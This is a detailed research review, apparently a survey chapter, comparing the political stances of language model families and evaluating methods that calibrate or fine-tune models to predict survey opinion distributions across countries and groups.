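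Random classifier errors make models look more alike than they are. Suppose a classifier mislabels one text in ten, whichever side the text takes. If one model favours a policy in 80% of its texts and another in 60%, the measured shares will be 74% and 58%, so a gap of 20 points shrinks to 16. In general, an error rate of e multiplies the gap by 1 − 2e. If the classifier is instead politically biased and labels progressive texts as neutral, it will shift every model's measured position to the right by a similar amount. This barely changes the distances between models but does change their distances from voters.

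In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) reduced this risk by having three models from different parts of the world vote on each text: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. None came from a developer whose models he was testing. The three mostly agreed, though they agreed least on the war between Russia and Ukraine. DeepSeek disagreed with the other two most often.

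Chalkidis also found that templates can push a model towards one side. He compared template prompts with more natural ones written by Claude Opus 4.8, on three policy issues and three conflicts. On a scale from −2 to 2, GPT 5.4 mini's answers to neutral prompts were on average 0.48 from the midpoint with templates and 0.07 with natural prompts. Most of the difference came from climate change and Ukraine. The template wording "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine", for example, already hints at a verdict. Grok 4.3 behaved similarly.

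Every model in a comparison receives the same prompts, so if the wording hints at an answer and all the models follow the hint, different model families will agree even if they would have differed on a more neutral request. Chalkidis wrote the issue descriptions for his own templates, though, so the effect in IssueBench may be larger or smaller.

### Six models before the Swedish election

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) is the best comparison of newer models, and adapts IssueBench to Sweden. In July and August 2026, shortly before the parliamentary election, the researchers gave six models Swedish writing requests about 107 policy proposals. Most of the proposals came from voting advice applications. For each proposal, the researchers averaged the scores of a model's texts on a scale from −2 (entirely against) to 2 (entirely in favour).

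They compared the models by the correlation between their positions and by the average difference. If one model always takes the same side as another but half as strongly, their correlation is 1, yet their positions differ. This table gives each model's average over its five comparisons:

| Model | Correlation with the others | Difference from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.823 | 0.236 |
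| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.822 | 0.238 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.807 | 0.257 |
| Mistral Large | 0.786 | 0.256 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 0.773 | 0.426 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.627 | 0.354 |

Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral are very similar, although their developers are in the United States, China and France. GPT ranks the proposals much as they do, but most of its texts were balanced on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok often takes sides and differs from the other models in which proposals it supports. The largest gap between any two models was 0.568, between GPT and Grok.

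Grok was more conservative than the other five models on migration, crime and gender. It averaged 1.22 on requiring teachers and health workers to report undocumented migrants, while the others averaged −0.03. It averaged −0.46 on introducing a third legal gender, while the others averaged 0.83.

The wording of these requests probably inflated support generally. In the neutral condition, for example, the models were asked for an essay on why Sweden *should* adopt the euro. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any of the 107 proposals. The five models other than Grok even supported both introducing a third legal gender and repealing the law that lets people change their legal gender, with averages of 0.83 and 0.79, which is hard to explain by political conviction. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the texts, and the researchers had not yet finished checking its classifications against human judgements.

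Bruinsma and colleagues also measured the distance from each model to Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but the differences were not statistically significant. The distances ranged from 1.45 to 1.92, so every model was much closer to the other models than to any party. This contrast is less informative than it seems, because the researchers coded each party as −2, −1, 1 or 2 on every proposal. Even a model that scored a neutral 0 throughout would be between 1 and 2 away from all of them.

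### Larger differences when models have to vote

Models that write similar essays can vote very differently. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) had four models vote on 5,555 divisive resolutions adopted by the United Nations General Assembly. GPT-5 voted yes on 97.3%, abstained on 1.5% and voted no on 1.2%. DeepSeek voted yes on 37.8%, abstained on 17.4% and voted no on 44.8%. Gemini was close to GPT-5, with 88.5% yes votes, while Claude Sonnet mostly voted yes but abstained on 18.7%.

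The total variation distance between GPT-5's and DeepSeek's overall vote shares is 0.595. Both voted on the same resolutions, so they must have voted differently on at least 59.5% of them. The actual share of disagreements could be higher, because two models can have the same overall vote shares and still disagree about individual resolutions.

A model's general tendency to say yes can also create a false resemblance to a human group. GPT-5 agreed most often with Timor-Leste, on 98.2% of their common votes. Both vote yes on nearly everything, so this agreement does not show that GPT-5 has absorbed Timorese foreign policy.

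Barmettler found differences of the same kind in the Swiss referendum votes of eight models, each of which voted in all four national languages:

| Model | Yes votes in German | Same vote in all four languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 97.9% |
| Claude | 50% | 93.8% |
| Qwen | 45% | 83.3% |
| Grok | 6% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek | 54% | 81.2% |
| Command A | 50% | 77.1% |
| Llama | 65% | 58.3% |
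| Mistral | 17% | 50.0% |

If Grok and Llama both answered every question, they must have voted differently on at least 59% of the referendums in German. They would agree much more in another comparison based only on which side of a moral question each model favoured.

Mistral answered yes to 17% of the referendums when asked in German and 82% when asked in Romansh, although it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions. Its answers in the two languages differed more from each other than the German answers of most pairs of model families did. Before attributing a difference to the model family, researchers should therefore check how much each model's answers change with the language, the wording or the order of the options.

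### Nine models on 24 issues

*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* compares the sides nine models take on 24 issues, many of them international disputes that American surveys leave out. The researchers asked about each issue in three wordings and counted a model's majority answer as its stance. According to the study's table of stances, all nine models took the same side on 11 issues. They all supported equal rights for women, for example, and sided with Ukraine against Russia and with Greece in its dispute with Turkey over the Aegean islands.

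GPT-5 and its predecessor GPT-4o agreed on all 24. The other models differed from GPT-5 on these issues:

| Model | Number | Issues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | causes of the Arab Spring |
| o3-mini | 2 | causes of the Arab Spring, Kashmir |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | Tibet, intervention to protect human rights |
| Grok-3-mini | 2 | children's autonomy, religion in politics |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | children's autonomy, causes of the Arab Spring |
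| DeepSeek | 6 | five on China, Kuril Islands |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | religion in politics, Tibet, China's artificial islands, causes of the Arab Spring, the name of the Persian Gulf, Kuril Islands, Crimea |

DeepSeek's answers supported the Chinese government on minority rights, Xinjiang, Tibet, the South China Sea and artificial islands. They described allegations of abuses in Xinjiang as unfounded and often politically motivated. Answers from every other model criticised China on at least three of these five topics.

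Mistral differed from GPT-5 on more issues than DeepSeek did, but its answers were unstable. Rewording the question changed Mistral's answer on 11 of the 24 issues, including four of the seven in the table. Rewording changed DeepSeek's answer on only one of the five Chinese issues. The researchers also gave DeepSeek counterarguments, arguments for both sides, a reversed question and a translation, and these changed its stance only on Xinjiang. A count of disagreements would make Mistral look like the family with the most distinctive politics, but many of its disagreements were probably noise.

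Like IssueBench, this study relied on models to classify the answers. Llama 3 8B identified the stances and Grok-3-mini checked them, and both were among the nine models tested. People checked a sample of 60 and found 58 correct. The study has no human respondents, so it can show that the models agree with each other but not whether they agree with any public. It also records only which side a model took, so two models that favoured India in the dispute over Kashmir, one firmly and one barely, count as identical.

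### Similar totals from different people

Models can give different answers for nearly every individual and still produce the same totals. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* compared six models from the GPT, DeepSeek, Llama and Gemini families on surveys of staff at security operations centres, which monitor an organisation's computers for attacks.

In one study, researchers first surveyed six experts about their use of AI. Each model then answered ten times as each expert, given details such as the expert's job and industry. The models rarely agreed with each other, and they agreed with the experts no better. The experts also disagreed among themselves, as one would expect from people with different jobs.

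In a second test, each model simulated the 20 participants of an earlier study on security alarms, and the researchers compared only the totals. The models' distributions were now close to each other and to the human one by the Jensen-Shannon measure.

The two results are compatible. Suppose two models each predict that three of six experts use AI to sort alarms, but one selects the first three experts and the other selects the last three. Both totals are 50%, so the distance between them is 0, but the predictions differ for every expert. The two tests also used different questions and different people, so part of the contrast may come from the surveys.

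The resemblance to the human totals faded when the researchers switched to the chi-square measure:

χ² = Σ (model share − human share)² / human share

Dividing by the human share gives errors on rare answers more weight. If 1% of people choose an option and a model says 10%, that option adds 0.81 to the total. If 41% choose it and the model says 50%, the same 9-point error adds only 0.02. The models gave rare answers too large a share, which the Jensen-Shannon measure hardly penalised. Rare answers are the ones that matter to a security team that wants to know about unusual practices.

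The researchers also simulated eight annual surveys published between 2017 and 2025. In every year, a model's answers were closest to its own answers on repeated runs, further from other models' answers and furthest from the human respondents' answers. Adding more model families would therefore have made the results look more certain without bringing them much closer to the practitioners' answers.

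### Shared stances, different predictions of groups

Two models can have the same default stance and still differ widely when a researcher asks them about particular groups. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy, and two models each support it in 70% of their default answers. When asked to predict support within each party, one model answers 65% for Democrats and 35% for Republicans, which is off by 5 points for each party. The other relies on stereotypes and answers 95% and 5%, which is off by 35 points for each.

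This happens with real models. IssueBench found almost no difference in stance between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, but they scored −21 and 10 respectively in SimBench, which tests how well models predict human answers. Claude and GPT have similar average leans in PoliticsBench, at 24.8 and 29.1 on a scale from −100 to 100, but in the comparison of EU countries described at the start, Claude's simulated averages followed the real ones much more closely than GPT's. The two studies may have tested different versions of Claude and GPT.

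Developers can teach a default stance to a small model as well as to a large one, but predicting a group's answers requires knowledge of the group and the ability to turn it into sensible percentages, which small models often lack. Models can also differ in their default stances but agree in their predictions. For example, a conservative model and a liberal one could both correctly report that 60% of Americans are uncomfortable with AI diagnoses.

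A researcher who wants to use several model families to predict survey results should therefore compare their predictions directly, rather than rely on evidence that the families' political leanings are the same or different.

### Developers' tests of even-handedness

Developers have begun to publish political tests of their own, but these measure something other than the match with a population. In November 2025 Anthropic released an automated test of *even-handedness*, meaning whether a model helps equally well with requests from opposing political sides. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that Anthropic made the method open source, so that other companies could use it. These are the results as given in eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*:

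| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledges opposing views |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | not given |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | not given |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% |

Four of the models score within three points of each other on even-handedness, so the test barely separates them. They differ more in how often they acknowledge the other side's arguments, which a user is more likely to notice in a single reply.

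Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies, including its own. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade the replies to a sample of 250 prompts. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of replies as even-handed when one was polite and neutral but did not do what the user asked. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on whether an unhelpful reply counts as bias.

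A model can score high for even-handedness and still have a default stance. In the Swedish study, Grok followed instructions to argue for a proposal in 93% of cases and against it in 97%, about as reliably as the other models, but it was still the most distinctive model when the researchers didn't assign it a side. The score also doesn't measure how well a model matches public opinion, since a model could help both sides equally well without being able to estimate how many people are on each.

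### Why the families resemble each other

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for similar answers across model families: the models learned from much of the same text, their developers tuned them towards similar goals, and most of the developers work in similar countries. Röttger and colleagues say their results can't determine the cause. The other comparisons can't either, because finished models from different families differ in many ways at once. The evidence still favours some explanations for particular patterns.

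Training on shared text could give models a common lean before any tuning. In *PoliticsBench*, a base version of Qwen averaged 25.7 and a tuned version averaged 26.1, so tuning doesn't seem to have produced the lean, at least in this pair. In an experiment by Feng and colleagues, cited by Röttger and colleagues, changing only the training text changed a model's politics.

The effect of language supports the same conclusion. For disputes between countries with different languages, the nine-model study asked each question in both languages, and the models' stances reversed in 36.7% of cases. GPT-4o-mini sided with Greece in Greek and with Turkey in Turkish, perhaps because its training text in each language mostly argued for that country's side.

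*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* argues that English text can't fully explain why models answer alike, because their answers were similar in every language it tested. But a model can carry what it learned in English into other languages, as Weeber and colleagues showed with party manifestos. Similar answers in Swedish or Thai could therefore still come from a common English source.

Tuning is a better explanation for some of the differences. Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's older tuned models matched different groups than its base models did. OpenAI's newer models also seem to take sides less. GPT-4o-mini took a side on just over half of the IssueBench issues in 2024, while GPT Chat Latest wrote mostly balanced texts on 72% of the Swedish proposals in 2026. The comparison is rough because the requests differed, but a change in tuning would easily explain the shift.

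Such changes can be deliberate. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic gives Claude standing instructions to use neutral terms and avoid unsolicited political opinions. Researchers who use a developer interface may bypass such instructions and measure something different from what the public sees. In Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that all except Grok had changed little in response to the shift in American politics. Grok was presumably trained on much of the same internet text as its competitors, so its different answers probably reflect its developer's choices more than its training data.

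Tuning can also produce a shared political lean without any political aim. Röttger and colleagues note that OpenAI's published guidelines tell models to encourage fairness and kindness. A model that follows them may end up supporting same-sex marriage, whether or not anyone at OpenAI intended it to agree with Democrats. They also cite Fulay and colleagues, who found that models trained to be truthful tended to lean left. If several companies train for fairness and truthfulness, their models could converge even without coordination between the companies.

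A model's country of development clearly affects its answers about that country's government. In IssueBench, Qwen and DeepSeek differed from the other models on Chinese politics, and DeepSeek did so again in the nine-model study. The evidence is much weaker on other topics. DeepSeek's positions on Swedish policy were close to those of Claude and Gemini, and the model that stood out was American. In IssueBench, the two models that differed most from each other overall were both Chinese. A developer's country can affect a model through routes such as the text a company collects or the answers it rewards during tuning. Tuning seems the likelier route, because DeepSeek's answers defended Chinese policy even in English, where criticism of that policy is easy to find.

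An experiment could separate these causes by changing one at a time. Researchers could tune copies of one base model with different developers' guidelines, then tune two different base models with the same guidelines, and measure how far apart all the resulting models' answers are. If the answers grouped by guidelines, tuning would be the main cause. If they grouped by base model, the main cause would be the training text.

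## Improving the match and testing it on new topics

Researchers can use people's answers to some survey questions to improve a model's predictions for other questions. *Supervised calibration* leaves the model unchanged and learns a correction to the percentages the model predicts for each answer. *Fine-tuning on survey distributions* trains the model further to match real survey results. Both usually raise the score. But the score can also rise without better predictions of public opinion, either because the model now spreads its answers more evenly or because the test questions resemble the training questions.

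### Correcting a model's shares

Suppose a model writes 75/25/0/0 for a question on which people split 45/25/15/15. This line turns the model's shares into the real ones:

corrected share = 0.15 + 0.4 × model's share

If the model writes 60/20/20/0 for a new question, the same line corrects this to 39/23/23/15. If people split 45/25/20/10, the correction reduces the total variation distance from 0.15 to 0.08. The corrected shares don't always add up to 100%, so each is finally divided by their total. On a yes-or-no question, for example, 80/20 becomes 47/23, which rescales to 67/33.

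No line fits every question exactly. The researcher therefore chooses the a and b that minimise the squared error

Σ [P(i) − (a + b · Q(i))]²

where P is the human share, Q is the model's share, and the sum runs over every option of every training question for every group. The correction depends only on the size of a share, so two options with equal shares stay equal. A line with a positive slope also can't change which option comes first. It can make a model less extreme, but it can't repair a prediction that favours the wrong answer.

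In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) tested this method on 15 models from the Claude, Llama, Mistral, OLMo 2 and Qwen families. They used 38 questions from OpinionQA, 40 from the WVS and 14 from the Wellcome Global Monitor, an international survey about science and health. They fitted a separate correction for each combination of model, survey, prompt and way of obtaining answers, using either a line or a random forest. They trained on 80% of the questions, used 10% to choose the type of correction, and kept 10% for testing, so OpinionQA and the WVS each had only about four test questions.

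Correction raised the alignment score in 94.8% of the combinations. The table shows the average score for one leading model from each family, with prompts that named no group. "Counted" means the researchers asked the model for a single answer five times and counted the answers.

| Survey | Counted, before | Counted, after | Percentages, before | Percentages, after | Equal shares (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
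| Wellcome | 0.651 | 0.838 | 0.823 | 0.876 | 0.818 |
| OpinionQA | 0.725 | 0.891 | 0.835 | 0.867 | 0.884 |
| WVS | 0.543 | 0.811 | 0.746 | 0.811 | 0.803 |

The study doesn't include the last column, but its results strongly suggest these values. On the WVS, the percentages from Claude 3.5, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral Large scored 0.752, 0.646 and 0.728 before correction, and all three scored 0.803 afterwards. Their corrected scores were also identical for people with high, middle and low incomes. This would happen if the fitted slope b were zero. Every option would then receive the same value a, whatever the model had written, and rescaling would turn these values into equal shares.

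If that is right, most of the improvement comes from flattening answers that were too concentrated. Corrected percentages clearly beat equal shares on the Wellcome questions, barely beat them on the WVS, and did worse on OpinionQA. Claude's percentages for OpinionQA scored 0.917 both before and after correction.

The same explanation also fits the study's finding that the error usually stopped falling after 1 to 10 training examples, where each example is one group's answers to one question. A correction needs very few examples to learn that answers should be flatter. For written percentages, putting five examples in the prompt instead of applying a correction gave similar scores, slightly better on OpinionQA (0.880 against 0.863) and slightly worse on the other two surveys.

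The correction improved the match for some groups and worsened it for others. On the Wellcome questions, the average score for written percentages rose from 0.697 to 0.811 for Central Africa and from 0.733 to 0.839 for South America. It fell from 0.862 to 0.841 for Northern Europe and from 0.856 to 0.826 for Australia and New Zealand. A single correction to unsteered answers moves them closer to some groups and further from others, so the groups that the model already matched best tended to lose. Much of the average gain came from one weak model, OLMo 2 7B, whose score for Central Africa rose from 0.380 to 0.790. These regional figures come from a handful of questions, and Kambhatla and colleagues found few significant differences for individual groups.

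### Training on survey distributions

Fine-tuning can change which answer the model favours, because it adjusts the model itself. For each training question, the researcher names a group in the prompt, reads the probabilities of the option letters, and adjusts the model to reduce

loss = average over questions and groups of KL(P‖Q)

Suppose people split 60/30/10 across three answers. If the model's probabilities are 90/8/2, the loss is 0.45 bits, and if training moves them to 70/22/8, it falls to 0.03 bits. This loss is the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's, the same direction used to train base models, and it discourages the narrow distributions that instruction tuning tends to produce.

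Some researchers minimise the cross-entropy instead:

−Σ P(i) · log Q(i) = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

The entropy of the human answers, H(P), stays the same during training, so minimising the cross-entropy has the same effect as minimising the KL divergence.

The training target matters more than the choice between these two losses. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained Llama 2 7B either on each group's full answer distribution or on only its most popular answer. Before this training, the model's Wasserstein distance on OpinionQA, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.173. It fell to 0.106 with the full distributions but only to 0.163 with the most popular answers.

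### New questions, groups and surveys in the United States

Suh and colleagues built SubPOP, a dataset whose 3,229 training questions come from 53 American Trends Panel surveys not used in OpinionQA. For each question, it gives the answers of 22 groups, such as Southerners, Republicans and Muslims. They trained four base models and tested them on the 500 contentious questions from OpinionQA and on 133 from the General Social Survey (GSS), which a different organisation runs. The table gives distances, so lower is better.

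| Model | OpinionQA, untrained | OpinionQA, trained | GSS, untrained | GSS, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.196 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| Equal shares | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.208 | 0.208 |
| Human resampling | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

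The last row shows how far random resamples of the respondents typically were from the original sample. On the GSS, Llama 3 70B covered 27% of the distance from equal shares to that limit before training and 64% after. Flattening can't explain this improvement, because the trained models were far closer to the public than equal shares were.

The gain on a new survey depended partly on the starting model. Suh's team also trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B. It did almost as well as the base version on OpinionQA (0.109 against 0.106) but clearly worse on the GSS (0.148 against 0.121).

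The match improved on all 14 surveys in this version of OpinionQA, but by different amounts. None of the training surveys was about guns, and on the gun survey the distance fell by 24% to 30% for the three smaller models, compared with 37% to 40% across all questions. On trust in science it fell by 54% to 67%, but the training data included a survey about COVID and scientists. Even the gun survey doesn't fully isolate a new topic, because general political surveys in the training data may have included questions about guns. Suh and colleagues searched for training and test questions with the same meaning, but they don't say that they removed those they found. The GSS result is therefore the stronger evidence.

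Training also helped with groups that were missing from the training data. For Llama 2 7B, it closed an average of 43% of the gap between the untrained model and the human limit for new groups, compared with 47% for the groups it had trained on. The average was 45% for the four age groups, even though the training data included no age groups. The weakest results were for people whose race was "Other" (28%) and Orthodox Christians (30%).

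A model could do fairly well on a new group just by predicting the general public's answers, so the researchers also checked whether the group's name affected the predictions. They compared each education group's real answers with the model's predictions for every other education group. Among real people, answers differ more between groups that are further apart in education. The trained model reproduced this pattern, including for four education levels absent from its training, while the untrained model did not.

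More training data would improve the match, but slowly. Training on a quarter of the data produced 72% to 78% of the improvement from using all of it. Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral 7B would need 25 times as much data, or about 80,000 questions, to reach a distance of 0.07 on OpinionQA. The American Trends Panel runs about 20 surveys a year, so it would take more than 60 years to ask that many questions.

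### New countries and new questions worldwide

In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained seven models with the same loss on 150 WVS questions and 46 countries. They tested the models on eight African countries, on 11 countries with medium GDP, and on a separate block of questions that includes interest in politics. They also repeated each test with a randomly chosen wrong country in the prompt. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so higher is better.

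| Countries | Questions | Untrained | Trained, wrong country | Trained, right country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | in training | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| Medium GDP | in training | 0.657 | 0.833 | 0.890 |
| In training | new | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| African | new | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |
| Medium GDP | new | 0.584 | 0.764 | 0.784 |

The trained model did well on a new country when its training data included other countries' answers to the same question. It did much worse on new questions, even for countries in the training data. About 82% of the average improvement remained when the prompt named a randomly chosen wrong country, so most of the improvement came from learning how people in general answer, or how evenly to spread its answers. This comparison slightly understates the effect of naming the right country, because the wrong country may happen to have similar opinions.

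The base version of Llama 3 8B, whose answers were less concentrated before training, scored only 0.01 to 0.02 higher on new questions afterward. The base models that Suh and colleagues trained improved far more on new topics. The most likely reason is that SubPOP has over 20 times as many training questions, though the two studies also differ in their populations and measures.

The trained Llama may have done well on familiar questions partly because it had memorized particular option letters. When Cao and colleagues shuffled the options, its scores on those questions fell by 0.06 to 0.08, more than when it was given the wrong country. Its scores on new questions fell by only about 0.02.

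Cao and colleagues conclude that new questions are generally harder than new countries. Their results support this for the Llama and Vicuna models but are mixed for three models based on Qwen. For the African countries, for example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.781 on training questions and 0.803 on new ones.

They also tested two of the trained models on Pew's Global Attitudes surveys. Llama 3 8B Instruct improved from about 0.61 to 0.76, and Vicuna 7B from about 0.68 to 0.72, so the benefit extends beyond WVS wording. But without a score for giving every answer option an equal share, we can't tell how much of the gain goes beyond flattening the models' predicted distributions.

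### One small model on opinion polls and Family Feud

In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on 70% of the questions in OpinionQA with a cross-entropy loss. Before training, the average Wasserstein distance between the model's and humans' answer distributions was 0.22 over the whole dataset. After training, it was 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on the test questions, so the model had not just memorised the training answers.

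Jo compared this improvement with the effect of adjusting only the model's temperature, which can flatten all of its answer distributions by the same rule. A single temperature, chosen to fit the training questions, reduced the distance to 0.17 without further training. This was just over half of the improvement. The rest required the model to change its answers in ways that depended on the question.

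Jo also trained the same model on *Family Feud*, a game show whose contestants guess the most common answers given by 100 people. A typical question asks for something people read besides books, and 49 people said magazines. These answers have no option letters and can be several tokens long, so the loss adds up the cross-entropy at each token and gives extra weight to the first. On new questions, training reduced the average total variation distance by 0.07, to 0.67. The share of questions on which none of the model's answers matched any given by the 100 people fell from about 30% to about 20%. Predicting open answers is harder than choosing between letters, although Jo used only 10% of the questions for training.

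Jo sorted Pew questions from 2016 to 2020 into eight subjects, including religion, gender, politics and technology. To test new topics, Jo trained a model on one subject at a time and tested it on the others. The match improved in all but one pairing. The largest gains were on trust in institutions after training on COVID or politics, and on everyday uses of technology after training on technology companies and AI.

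Jo concludes that transfer depends on how closely two topics are related. That is plausible, but flattening would also produce gains almost everywhere. Two of the three largest gains were on trust, which may only mean the untrained model was especially bad at those questions. Comparing the results with equal shares on each topic could separate these explanations.

Training also changed abilities unrelated to opinion. After training on OpinionQA, the model became less accurate in nearly all the subjects Jo plotted from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, though its ordinary conversation seemed unchanged. After training on Family Feud, it did better on MMLU but cut off about a third of its short stories and told jokes without punchlines. Jo suggests that training on short answers taught it to stop early.

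Results from one billion-parameter model can show that these effects are possible, but not that they are typical. The four larger models in SubPOP support Jo's finding that training carries over to new questions. There is no such support for the pattern of transfer between topics or the damage to other abilities, and a larger model might behave differently. A pollster can avoid the damage by keeping a separate copy of the model for predictions.

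### Separating transfer from memory

Randomly dividing question-and-group pairs between the training and test sets is the weakest test. If a model trains on Democrats' answers to a question, it has learned a lot about how Republicans will answer it, as the results for new countries show. All groups' answers to a question should therefore go in the same set.

Holding out single questions still leaves very similar ones in the training data. Pew often asks a series of questions with the same options, such as how much priority the government should give to education, then health, then defence. Holding out a whole topic removes most of these. Holding out a whole survey also changes the wording, the respondents and the organisation asking the questions. The researcher should also repeat the test on another model family, in case the result depends on one developer's training.

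In this table, "passed" means that the trained or corrected answers beat both the original model and equal shares. "Improved" means that they beat the original model but either did not clearly beat equal shares or have no published comparison with them.

| Study | New questions | New topics | New survey | Several model families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | passed | improved on all 14 surveys | passed | passed with Llama and Mistral |
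| Cao and colleagues | improved | improved, slightly for a base model | improved, two models | improved with all three |
| Jo | improved | improved in all but one pairing | not tested | not tested |
| Kambhatla and colleagues | passed on Wellcome, improved on the others | not tested separately | passed on Wellcome only | improved with all five |

To test calibration on a new survey, Kambhatla's team fitted the correction on two surveys and applied it to the third. When the models wrote out percentages and the prompt named no group, their average score rose from 0.803 to 0.846 on Wellcome, from 0.809 to 0.874 on OpinionQA and from 0.777 to 0.785 on the WVS. Giving every answer option an equal share would probably have scored 0.818, 0.884 and 0.803, in the same order, so the corrected answers beat that baseline only on Wellcome.

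None of these tests rules out the possibility that the models memorized survey results during their original training, because every survey used for testing took place before developers released the models. Without fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B hardly beat a guess of equal shares for every answer, which suggests that it wasn't reproducing published figures, but fine-tuning could have made such figures easier to retrieve. To rule this out, researchers would have to register a fine-tuned model's predictions before a new survey begins, as Bafna and colleagues did with GPT-4.1.

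## Checking a good score for errors it hides

A model can predict well what share of people will choose each answer in a new survey and still misrepresent those people. Most scores compare answers one question at a time, for a whole population or a large group, so they can't show whether each simulated person has a consistent outlook, whether opinions are combined realistically, or whether errors in small groups cancel out. The scores also apply only to the form of question that the researcher used.

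### Variety among people

The quickest check is to divide the variance of the simulated answers to a question by the variance of the real ones. The ratio is 1 when the simulated answers vary as much as the real ones, and 0 when they are all the same. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions*, found an average ratio of 0.72 when six models answered 20 questions in the roles of 978 real Americans.

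A good ratio on every question can hide unrealistic combinations of answers. Suppose the public splits evenly on 20 yes-or-no policy questions, and the simulated people answer each one by tossing a coin. Every ratio would be about 1, but no simulated person would be consistently left-wing or right-wing. A researcher therefore also has to compare simulated and real people on their answers to many questions at once.

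Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, made this comparison with 1,991 Chileans, 843 French people and 434 Brazilians, all online volunteers. They used 20 choices from each person, each between two policy proposals. They then gave a model the person's age, sex and position on a left–right scale, along with the same pairs of proposals, and had it choose A or B. In Chile, they tested nine open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families at three temperatures. In France and Brazil, they tested one model from each family.

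To measure variety, they trained a neural network to place people and proposals on a two-dimensional map and predict the choices from those positions. They made one map from the real choices and one from each set of simulated choices, aligned the maps by their proposals, and compared how widely the people were scattered. The variance of the simulated people's positions was 0.4% to 6.2% of the human variance in Chile, 2.5% to 4.3% in Brazil and 8.6% to 10.5% in France. It was below the human variance in all 270 repetitions with different starting values for the network. Because variance is based on squared distance, 10% means that simulated people were typically about a third as far from the centre as real people.

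The method may exaggerate the loss of variety. The researchers rotated and rescaled the simulated map to line up its proposals as closely as possible with those on the other map. When the two layouts have little in common, the closest fit shrinks the simulated map almost to a point, which also pulls the simulated people closer together. The layouts had very little in common in Chile, where the distances between proposals on the two maps had correlations of only 0.02 to 0.14. The low percentages therefore probably reflect both too little variety among the simulated people and a wrong picture of which policies go together.

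The personas also limited the variety of answers. Each gave only three traits, and a model at temperature 0 gives the same answer for any two people with identical personas who judge the same pair of proposals.

Other results from the study don't depend on the map. In Chile, the models made the same choice as the real person 51.0% to 57.1% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. On a smaller set of choices that the researchers held back, the models matched 53.0% to 61.4%, while a rule based only on each proposal's popularity matched 67.9%. Swapping the positions of the two proposals changed 12.3% to 31.2% of the models' choices across the three countries, which is another case of the order bias described earlier.

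Fuentes-Jofre and Candia then changed one line of the prompt. The original gave each person's political position as a number without saying which end of the scale was left. The new version labelled the ends "extreme left" and "extreme right". They tested it on one model, Qwen3-32B, which they chose after seeing the earlier results. In the table, "political division" is the correlation, across proposals, between the left-right gap among real people and the gap among simulated people. "Variety" is the simulated people's variance on the map as a share of the real people's variance. Both are for the proposals in their original order.

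| Country | Political division, no labels | Political division, labels | Variety, no labels | Variety, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | −0.44 | 0.41 | 6.2% | 1.6% |
| France | 0.49 | 0.83 | 10.3% | 28.1% |
| Brazil | 0.41 | 0.77 | 3.1% | 18.5% |

Without the labels, the simulated Chilean left tended to favour what the real Chilean right favoured. The labels corrected this, but the simulated Chileans became even more alike, and the simulated left and right differed about 2.7 times as much as the real ones. In France and Brazil, the gain in variety depended on the order of the proposals. When the researchers reversed the order, variety with labels was only 8.7% in France and 3.2% in Brazil.

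The labels changed between 20.5% and 28.1% of the model's choices but raised its agreement with individuals by only 3.1 to 4.2 percentage points. Even that gain is doubtful in France and Brazil, where the data put each person's chosen proposal first, as option A. A model that always picks A would therefore agree with everyone in the original order. In France, the labels raised agreement by 12.1 points in that order and lowered it by 6.0 points in the reverse order, because they made the model pick the first proposal more often. The Brazilian results have the same pattern.

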